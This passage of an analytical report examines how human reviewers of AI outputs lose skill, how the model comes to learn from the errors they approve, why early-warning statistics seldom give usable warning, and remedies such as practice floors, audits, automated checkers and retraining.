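The lag-1 autocorrelation and the variance of x should then rise. The autocorrelation, which is the correlation between one measurement and the next, equals φ. The variance is proportional to 1/(1 − φ²), because much of each shock remains when the next one arrives.

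In the worked example with every label audited, the skilled state disappears when the new-error rate falls to 2 per cent. Close to that point, practice and forgetting almost balance over a wide range of skill, so a team recovers slowly from a disturbance. If unused skill has a half-life of three months and the firm tests its reviewers every quarter, the autocorrelation rises from 0.35 at a new-error rate of 2.5 per cent to 0.66 at 2.1 per cent, and the variance rises by about 55 per cent.

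Park and colleagues suggest watching for such signals in measures of human skill, but they did not test the idea.

### The record in lakes, climate and beehives

Experiments support the theory. *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system* reports that laboratory populations of cyanobacteria recovered more slowly from disturbances near the threshold. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes a whole-lake experiment by Carpenter and colleagues in which variance and autocorrelation rose before the lake changed state.

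In geological records, autocorrelation also rose before each of eight ancient, abrupt climate changes. When Wageningen University and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (2008) announced this work, they added that human influence on today's climate is too fast for the method, which needs long records. A more detailed ice-core record shows no such signal before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age.

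Most of this evidence comes from systems that people already knew had tipped. A manager also needs to know how often the same signals appear in systems that do not tip. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested this on long plankton records from nine lakes. Treating plant and animal plankton separately gave 18 cases, of which only four had a shift that fitted the theory. The best group of methods had a 59 per cent probability of classifying monthly records correctly and a 71 per cent probability for yearly records, and neither was clearly better than chance.

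A machine-learning detector flagged 92 per cent of the monthly records that were heading for such a shift, but it also flagged 80 per cent of those that were not. If one review team in ten were near a threshold, nearly nine tenths of the alarms from a detector like this would be false. Another version of the detector missed 88 per cent of the approaching shifts.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared five honey bee colonies that collapsed with five that survived. The paper scored each indicator by how well it separated the two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On two versions of the temperature record, variance scored 0.32 and 0.53, and autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.66, though ten colonies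 are too few for a precise estimate.

Temperature was also an imperfect measure of colony size. It sometimes stayed steady while the colony shrank, much as the rate of caught errors can stay flat while reviewers lose skill.

Variance and autocorrelation can give conflicting signals. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* reports that before a marine ecosystem shifted in 1988, variance in one plankton species rose but stayed within its historical range, while autocorrelation fell.

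### Three ways of tipping

Some of these failures occur because a system can tip without slowing down first. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes tipping caused by a change in a parameter, by random shocks and by the speed of change.

A review team can tip when a parameter crosses its critical value. This can happen if the model gradually improves until reviewers find too little to correct, or if hidden error slowly builds up. Variance and autocorrelation can be warning signs of this kind of tipping, provided that conditions change much more slowly than skill recovers. A firm that switches models every few months may not meet this condition.

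The warning can also come late. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several variables, the usual signals may appear only very close to the threshold. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) describes cases where one system drives another and only the first gives a warning. Reviewer skill and hidden error are also linked, so testing skill alone might miss a signal.

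**A shock pushes the system over a basin boundary.** In the worked example with every label audited and a new-error rate of 2.1 per cent, skill is stable at 0.65 and the boundary is at 0.35. If half the team leaves at once and beginners with no skill replace them, average skill drops to 0.33 and keeps falling. At a new-error rate of 2.5 per cent, the same departures would lower average skill from 0.8 to 0.4, which is above the boundary of 0.2, so it would recover.

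A firm cannot use the statistics to anticipate such an event, because the team's recovery does not change beforehand. It can only estimate how far its team is from the boundary and how large a shock is plausible.

A temporary change can also act as a shock if it lasts too long. Lambiotte simulated a period in which AI became more attractive, for example because of low prices. If people reconsidered their use of AI about once a week, a 15-week period had no lasting effect, but after 17 weeks every simulated group kept relying on AI even though the advantage had gone.

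**Conditions change faster than skill can follow.** Suppose each model release brings new kinds of error that make part of the reviewers' skill obsolete. Reviewers relearn, but they always lag somewhat behind. In the simplest model by Ashwin and colleagues, this lag equals the speed of the change divided by the speed of recovery, and the system tips if the lag exceeds the distance to the boundary.

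This rule is too optimistic when recovery weakens far from equilibrium. In one of their standard examples, the true limit on the speed of change is a quarter of what the rule gives. In the worked example, with a new-error rate of 2.5 per cent and a three-month half-life, the rule puts the limit on skill lost to new releases at 0.21 a month, but the full equation gives only about 0.05. If reviewers lose 0.03 a month, they settle about 0.11 below their usual skill. If they lose 0.06 a month, practice cannot keep up and their skill collapses, although they would have kept it if the same changes had come more slowly.

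Proverbio and colleagues say theory predicts no slowing down before this kind of tipping. Fast change can also delay the visible effects. In one of Lambiotte's simulations, where AI improved quickly, the state of low AI use disappeared when the benefit of AI reached 0.82, but most people were using it only when the benefit reached 1.11, about 29 weeks later if they reconsidered weekly.

### Does a review team produce enough data?

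A firm that tests quarterly gets four observations a year. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that autocorrelation has risen from 0.35 to 0.66, it would need about 120 tests at each level, or 60 years in total. In the worked example with 2 per cent of labels audited and monthly retraining, skill collapses after 47 months, allowing only 15 quarterly tests. Sampling error makes the problem worse by hiding part of the correlation between tests.

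Simulations of ecosystems lead to similar conclusions. In *No warning for slow transitions*, van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021) took 2,500 measurements of each simulated system before it tipped. The signals rose significantly in about 40 per cent of slow systems and about 90 per cent of systems that responded five times as fast. A firm would need 625 years to collect 2,500 quarterly tests. Proverbio and colleagues simulated bee colonies and found no lasting significant signal in a one-year record, however often they sampled it. In a much longer record, the signal took about 1,600 days to become significant.

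Testing every day would not help much, because the record has to cover many recoveries. Van der Bolt and colleagues note that 30 seconds are enough to assess a person's balance, since the body corrects its posture about three times a second. Those 30 seconds cover about 90 recoveries. Reviewers in the worked example take about three months to recover most of a small loss, so 90 recoveries would take more than 20 years.

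A company with 30 similar teams could collect 120 tests in a year. But if the teams all use the same AI model, one release may disturb them all at once, and their results will not be independent.

Measuring recovery directly is more practical. A firm could let some randomly chosen reviewers rely fully on the AI until their skill is ten points below their colleagues', then return them to normal work. After four months, about three points of the gap would remain if the new-error rate were 2.5 per cent, and about seven if it were 2.1 per cent. The firm could distinguish these results with about 2,000 seeded errors in each group.

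The level of skill is even easier to measure. Between the same two error rates, stable skill falls from 0.80 to 0.65, and two tests with 400 seeded errors each would almost certainly detect the drop. The firm would then know that its reviewers are getting worse, but not where the threshold is, because that depends on the effort curve.

### A workable set of indicators

With so little data, a firm should rely mainly on levels and trends and use recovery times as extra evidence. Eight quarterly tests with 400 seeded errors each would probably reveal a steady fall of one point per quarter if nothing else affected the scores. The table shows how each indicator would look in the three outcomes.

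| Indicator | Stable oversight | Slow undetected drift | Runaway entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided skill, tested quarterly | high, and dips fade | high or slowly falling | falls to a low level and stays there |
| Seeded errors caught in normal work | steady share | steady or slowly falling share | almost none |
| Errors in a random audit of approvals | few, with no trend | more in each audit | many |
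| Reviewers below a minimum skill | few | few, or slowly increasing | most |
| Recovery after a known disturbance | equally fast each time | equally fast or slower each time | little or none |
| Caught-error rate | flat, or falling as the model improves | flat or falling | falls towards zero |

The caught-error rate can look the same in stable oversight and in drift, so it is useful only alongside the other measures. If audits find more errors while reviewers' unaided skill stays high, hidden error is probably building up. If reviewers catch fewer seeded errors in normal work but do as well as before in unaided tests, they are probably paying less attention rather than losing skill.

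If auditors rely on past approvals, entrenchment will look like stable oversight in the audit row of the table.

The firm should also decide in advance what result will count as an alarm. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* cautions that indicators tuned to past tipping points may miss future ones or give false alarms. A firm whose oversight has never collapsed has no past case to tune them on.

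## Preventing collapse and recovering from it

A firm can require reviewers to practise, change how readily they trust the model, test them regularly, or add an automated checker. In the worked example, some of these measures change the levels at which reviewer skill and model error settle, others only slow a decline, and a better checker can start one.

### Requiring practice

Under a practice floor, reviewers do at least a share m of the work without AI help. On the rest they behave as before and do a share u of the judging, so their total effort is m + (1 − m)u. Skill then stands still when

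s/(1 − s) = (α/δ)(m + (v/k)²)/(1 − m)

With a floor, reviewers keep practising even when they catch nothing, so skill cannot settle at zero.

Suppose again that people learn four times as fast as they forget, k is 2 per cent and there are no hidden errors. If the new-error rate is also 2 per cent, v/k equals s, and a 10 per cent floor gives

0.9s = 4(0.1 + s²)(1 − s)

Reviewer skill settles at about 0.74, the only solution between 0 and 1, whatever level it starts from. A floor of just over 2 per cent would be enough to remove the collapsed state, but skill would then settle at only 0.63.

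The table shows where skill settles from a skilled start if auditors check every label.

| New-error rate | No floor | 10% floor | 20% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 2.0% | 0.50, about to disappear | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 1.8% | 0 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 1.0% | 0 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| almost 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

At a new-error rate of 2 per cent, the floor keeps reviewers skilled enough to find errors, and finding errors makes them check more of the remaining work. When errors are very rare, the floor has to supply all the practice, and keeping skill at 0.8 would take a floor of 50 per cent. A firm therefore has to raise its floor as the model improves.

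The bottom row of the table depends on how people learn, but not on the effort curve, which is the least certain part of the worked example. If learning builds on existing skill, a 10 per cent floor on its own leaves skill below 0.01, and the floor has to exceed 20 per cent to preserve much skill.

A floor also helps the model less than it helps the reviewers. With 2.5 per cent new errors and 2 per cent of labels audited, the original example ended with no reviewer skill and a total error of 56 per cent. A 10 per cent floor keeps skill at 0.67, but total error still reaches 31 per cent because reviewers still cannot see the learned errors. Total error settles at about 6 per cent if reviewers work out the floor cases from the accounting rules, the firm trains the model on their answers, and reviewers catch learned errors in those cases as easily as new ones. A firm that uses the floor only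 as practice and discards the answers loses this benefit.

### How much practice is enough?

Park and colleagues simulated mandatory practice at an AI capability of 0.9. Average skill ended at 0.159 with no mandatory practice, 0.218 with 10 per cent, 0.305 with 20 per cent and 0.528 with 40 per cent. They emphasise that the 20 per cent rule preserves 92 per cent more capability than no rule, but it still leaves average skill far below its starting level of about 0.8. Only the 40 per cent rule keeps average skill above 0.5, the level they treat as resilient.

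Their rule looks weak partly because people in their simulations learn only 1.7 times as fast as they forget. With that ratio, the floor equation above gives a skill of 0.29 for people who do a fifth of the work unaided and delegate the rest. This is close to 0.305 partly by luck, since the two models use different learning rules, but it shows why a firm can't copy a percentage from elsewhere without knowing its own learning-to-loss ratio.

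Park and colleagues also found that AI failures preserve skill. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, average skill ended at 0.346, compared with 0.127 when it never failed. Scheduled practice seems a better way to preserve skill, because the firm can choose cases where mistakes do little harm.

Some industries already require a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan describe the US rule for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, roughly a tenth of full-time hours, to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Every operator also takes an annual test and practises specified emergencies. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft they fly within the previous 90 days.

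Neither rule is equivalent to a 10 per cent minimum for reviewers, because time at the controls can include a lot of automation. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but in 2016 government auditors found that the regulator was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so. The rules show that an industry can operate under a practice requirement, but Gan and Gan cite no evidence that isolates how much skill it preserves. They suggest that firms borrow the three parts of the reactor rule (a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test and a supervised return) and base the minimum on how many errors reviewers must be able to detect, not on hours.

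*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) points out that keeping a worker involved who performs worse than the AI lowers current results while it builds skill. Dedicated training may be a cheaper way to build skill at first. In a numerical illustration, Gan and Gan assume that the first units of skill cost 0.15 each through training and 1 each through routine practice, and that training becomes more expensive as the organisation adds more of it. They also cite a review in which medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training, so not all practice has to take place on live work.

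A firm must also decide who practises. In the worked example, with a new-error rate of 1.8 per cent, ten reviewers who each do 10 per cent of their work unaided each keep a skill of 0.68. If one reviewer does all the unaided work instead, that person becomes fully skilled and the other nine lose their skill, so average skill falls to 0.1. Frigerio and colleagues find a related trade-off in their population model. When people often switch between working with and without AI, their skills stay similar but the group is more likely to get locked into AI use. When they stay with one way of working, lock-in weakens but the group can split into experts and people who depend on AI. A firm might reasonably want both a minimum of unaided work for everyone and a few people who work mostly unaided and can train the others.

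### Changing how people adjust their reliance

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, slowing down every change in reliance helps only learners who are worse than the AI and harms those who are better.

Huang and Vishnoi therefore propose an asymmetric rule, under which people reduce their reliance faster when the AI does worse than they do, and increase it at the usual speed when the AI does better. Doubling the speed of reduction enlarges the high-skill basin, but only people who are already better than the AI benefit. The rule leaves the equations unchanged for everyone else, so a novice who starts outside the basin stays outside it.

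Huang and Vishnoi also propose adding a perceived burden to each use of the AI, through extra steps or a reward for independent work. On their scale, an AI with a skill of 0.8 has a loss of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Adding a burden of 0.05 raises this to 0.09, the loss of an AI with a skill of 0.7. If forgetting is twice as strong as learning, a learner as good as the AI seems to be could then hand over up to 18 per cent of the tasks, instead of 11 per cent, and keep their skill. The added burden moves the boundary in the learner's favour at every skill level, but the learner gives up help that would have improved today's work. A penalty for AI-written answers that a teacher detects works the same way. They support these proposals with equations and simulations, not experiments.

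For reviewers, the asymmetric rule does not account for hidden errors, because it relies on evidence that the AI has done badly and hidden errors produce none. In the worked example, the conditions for a skilled state do not depend on the speed of adjustment, so when a better model has removed that state, slower adjustment only postpones the collapse.

Changing what reviewers respond to could do more. In the worked example, their effort depends on the errors they catch, so it falls when their skill falls. Suppose the firm instead tells them the total error rate its auditors find, and they respond to it as strongly as to errors they catch themselves. Worse reviewing would then no longer make the model look better, which breaks the loop. With 5 per cent of labels audited and 2.5 per cent new errors, skill settles at 0.95 and total error at 4.6 per cent, compared with 0.70 and 14.5 per cent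 before. With every label audited and 1.8 per cent new errors, skill settles at 0.76 instead of collapsing.

That assumption is generous, because a number in a monthly report may affect people less than a mistake they found themselves. Also, in some search studies that Caruso and colleagues reviewed, people became reluctant to report rare targets only when they received feedback. Telling reviewers that errors are rare could have the same effect. A firm could test this cheaply by giving the figures to half of its reviewers and comparing how many seeded errors each half catches.

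### Testing reviewers regularly

Tests preserve little skill by themselves. A reviewer who judges 80 test cases among 8,000 ordinary ones gets the equivalent of a 1 per cent practice floor. Tests are mainly valuable because the firm can use the results to decide whom to retrain, which instructions to rewrite and whose labels to distrust.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes such a system at Meta. Businesses use AI agents to answer their customers. People and AI judges separately label whether each conversation succeeded, and a stronger reviewer decides when they disagree. Experts maintain a "golden set" of conversations with settled labels. The company tests its reviewers on this set every two weeks and also slips some of these conversations into the normal queue unannounced.

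These tests led to more than 70 changes in who reviewed what, and results below the required standard led to investigations. On one product, the share of failed conversations recognised by reviewers recovered from 58% to 80%. On another, the share of cases in which they noticed that the business had not supplied the necessary information rose from 24% to 81%.

Luo and Gao state that these recoveries were not measured in controlled comparisons. Investigations start after unusually bad results, which tend to improve anyway. Moving weak reviewers to other work also raises the average, even if nobody learns anything. The two figures count only the problems reviewers found, so some of the improvement could come from reviewers being more willing to report problems. The episodes show that a company can detect poor review and see it improve, but not how much of the improvement the tests caused.

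The same study gives a strong reason to check the whole system against audited labels. The AI judges had been in use for more than a year, and measurements of their separate parts looked acceptable, but the first full audit found that they detected the agent's failures no better than chance. After repeated audits and revisions, their score (the share of real failures they flagged minus the share of false alarms) rose from −0.02 to 0.55.

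Human reviewers improved over the same period, by 0.11 to 0.16 on four measures, and then levelled off. Later, their labels fully matched the audit labels, which Luo and Gao treat as a failure of the measurement rather than perfect reviewing. A firm should likewise suspect its audit if its auditors suddenly agree with everything its reviewers approve.

### Adding a better checker

An automated checker can remove errors before or after people review the outputs, and in the worked example reviewers keep their skill only if it runs after them. The model makes new errors in 2.5 per cent of outputs, and auditors check 5 per cent of the labels. If the checker runs first and catches half of the new errors, reviewers see new errors in only 1.25 per cent of outputs. That is too few to keep them in practice, so their skill collapses and 20 per cent of the outputs that reach them end up wrong. If it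 runs after the reviewers and catches half of the errors they missed, they keep a skill of 0.77, and 7.6 per cent of the outputs that reach them are wrong. This assumes that knowing about the later check doesn't make reviewers less careful.

Gan and Gan study a checker that people use while they review. The more evidence the checker provides, the fewer errors an extra unit of human skill catches, so an organisation has less reason to pay for skill. They solve for the policy that minimises the cost of skill and errors over time. The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

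| Checker | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisations in this illustration foresee the loss of skill and bear all the harm from their errors. Averaged over good and bad periods, the organisation with the weakest checker misses 15 per cent of errors and the one with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent. The losses of the one with the best checker are concentrated in the periods when the checker is down, when it misses 41.3 per cent of errors. An organisation that bears only 30 per cent of the harm keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, it detects 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 per cent for an organisation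 that bears all the harm.

These results come from chosen parameters, and the conclusion can reverse. If human expertise makes a tool more useful, a better tool gives the organisation more reason to maintain that expertise. In Gan and Gan's own equations, skill and checking can also reinforce each other when detection is low and the organisation allows very few false alarms.

One remedy is to require organisations to be able to detect a minimum share of errors without the checker. A 50 per cent minimum adds nothing to costs for the organisations with the two weaker checkers, which already have enough skill, but raises costs by about 15 per cent for the one with the best checker. Another remedy is to flag more cases while the checker is down. If the organisation with the best checker accepts false alarms on 20 per cent of clean cases instead of 5 per cent, it immediately detects 50.6 per cent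 of errors instead of 21.5 per cent, but has more cases to recheck or delay.

A checker built from another AI model may also share the first model's mistakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) warns that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence for this reason. The argument is theoretical, but it applies directly to hidden errors. A checker trained on last year's approvals, for example, will also accept a new roof as a repair. The paper recommends simulated practice for people alongside better tools.

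### Holding skill in reserve

Training that begins when a checker fails cannot help with the decisions that people must make before it takes effect. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill an organisation needs beforehand. Suppose it requires one unit of skill, loses 10 per cent per period, and has to wait four periods for new training to count. If it starts with exactly one unit, it has 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 units in the next three periods, all below the requirement. To have one unit left in the fourth period, it must start with

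1/0.9³ = 1.372 units

To calculate the reserve it needs, the organisation divides the required skill by the share that survives each period, once for every period of waiting after the first. If it lost 15 per cent of its skill per period, it would need 1.63 units. It needs a smaller reserve if people already in training will finish in time, or if staff regain skill by checking manually during the failure.

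The factor of 1.372 applies to the square of the sensitivity index d′ that comes from training, so a firm cannot find the detection rate it needs at the start by multiplying its target rate by 1.372. With Gan and Gan's values for untrained people and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, reviewers need to start by detecting about 60 per cent of errors to keep detecting at least 50 per cent throughout the four periods.

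### Why relearning speed decides who can return

Reviewers who have lost their skill have to regain it while the AI is still available. Lambiotte models this for workers who copy more successful colleagues. Workers lose skill when they use AI and regain it when they work without it. Fully skilled work without AI is worth 1, and AI-assisted work has a fixed value b.

Suppose everyone uses AI and has lost all skill, and then one person stops using it. Their work is worth almost nothing at first, but it improves with practice until they go back to the AI. For the whole group to return to working without AI, each person who stops must, on average, persuade more than one colleague to stop before going back themselves. Lambiotte proves that this happens if a person's average skill during their time without AI exceeds b.

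The speed of forgetting does not matter here, because everybody has already forgotten everything. What matters is how much the person relearns before giving up. Let ρ be the speed of relearning divided by the rate at which people go back to AI. If people copy each other almost regardless of who is doing better, a case called weak selection, the average skill is

ρ/(1 + ρ)

Suppose people reconsider weekly and change course about half the time, a rate of 0.5 a week, and relearn at a rate of 0.2 a week. Then ρ is 0.4 and the average skill is 0.29, so the group can return only if AI-assisted work is worth less than 29 per cent of fully skilled work. But skilled people would have adopted AI only if AI-assisted work was worth at least as much as their own. If it is worth between 29 and 100 per cent of fully skilled work, a group can stay in either state.

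When people pay more attention to who does better, the threshold for return rises slightly, to 0.32. In simulations with 10,000 AI users, 20 people who stopped using AI could bring the group back only below about this threshold, whether skill faded slowly or four times as fast. Doubling the speed of relearning raised the threshold to 0.49. Staying off the AI for longer also helps because people regain more skill. At a relearning rate of 0.2 a week, a person has regained 18 per cent of full skill after one week and 86 per cent after ten.

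Before the collapse, faster forgetting lowers the tipping point. With b at 0.6, a group whose skills have adjusted to its habits tips at 71 per cent AI users if skill fades slowly and at 48 per cent if it fades four times as fast. Faster forgetting also shortens the time a temporary advantage of AI must last to lock people in. In Lambiotte's simulation, where the value of AI-assisted work doubles for a while, the advantage must last about 16 weeks, roughly three times the period over which skills adapt. That rises to about 37 weeks if skill fades a quarter as fast and falls to 11 weeks if it fades four times as fast. When fewer people try the other way of working on their own initiative, AI use spreads more slowly and lock-in takes about 24 weeks instead of 16.

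Lambiotte concludes that training for people who return to independent work should make recovery easier, while tools that keep users mentally engaged should mainly slow lock-in. This distinction is useful, but his model describes workers who choose their own tools, whereas reviewers' employers decide how they work. The workers' mistakes also don't change the AI, and he did not fit the model to data.

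Relearning also has a special role because of how he divides up people's time. Each worker either practises or forgets, and those who try to return start with no skill. A reviewer in the worked example both practises and forgets every day, so the level at which skill settles depends on the ratio between the speeds of learning and forgetting.

Recovery is also slower if learning builds on existing skill. Park and colleagues varied the constant that lets people in their model start learning from nothing. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.25 shortened recovery from 77.8 to 28 units of time. They recommend protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships, which let people start learning again.

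### Retraining the people and cleaning the labels

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes lost skill as the learning problem caused by AI that is, in principle, simplest to fix, because the remedy is to restore the missing practice. That may be enough for a doctor whose AI tool does not learn from the doctor's mistakes. In the review loop, however, the model has already learned from labels that reviewers approved when their skill was low, and training the reviewers does not change those labels.

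Even if every reviewer regained full skill overnight and let no new errors through, the old errors would still look like normal answers. They would never go away unless auditors corrected some of the labels. If auditors corrected 2 per cent of the labels at each retraining, halving the hidden errors would take 34 retrainings, or almost three years at one a month. At 25 per cent, it would take between two and three retrainings.

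The next table starts from the collapsed state in the worked example, where reviewers have no skill, total error is 56 per cent, and 2 per cent of labels are audited. New errors continue to appear in 2.5 per cent of outputs.

| Measure | Skill settles at | Total error settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Train reviewers to 0.8 once | 0 | 56% |
| Audit 25% of labels | 0 | 9.3% |
| Audit 25% and train reviewers to 0.8 once | 0.79 | 4.0% |
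| 10% practice floor | 0.67 | 31% |
| 10% practice floor and audit 25% | 0.84 | 3.7% |

Training reviewers once works only if the labels improve soon enough. With monthly model retraining and a three-month half-life for unused skill, newly trained reviewers' skill first falls from 0.8 to just under 0.6, because the model's learned errors still leave them little to find. As the auditors remove those errors, reviewers find more new ones and their skill recovers. The practice floor is slower and takes roughly a year to bring skill back to 0.7, but it doesn't depend on how soon the labels improve.

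Learned errors follow patterns, so a firm can correct its labels faster than it would by auditing at random. When an auditor finds one roof wrongly filed as a repair, the firm should search the archive for every similar invoice, correct them together and find out why reviewers approved them. Luo and Gao's system separates these tasks. When a person and an AI judge disagree, the cause may be a wrong label, an unclear instruction or a faulty judge, and each needs a different correction. The experts sometimes had to revise their own reference labels too.

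The firm then has to retrain the model on the corrected archive and test it on new, independently checked cases of the same kind. Until the archive is corrected, reviewers in training should learn from the accounting rules rather than from past approvals.
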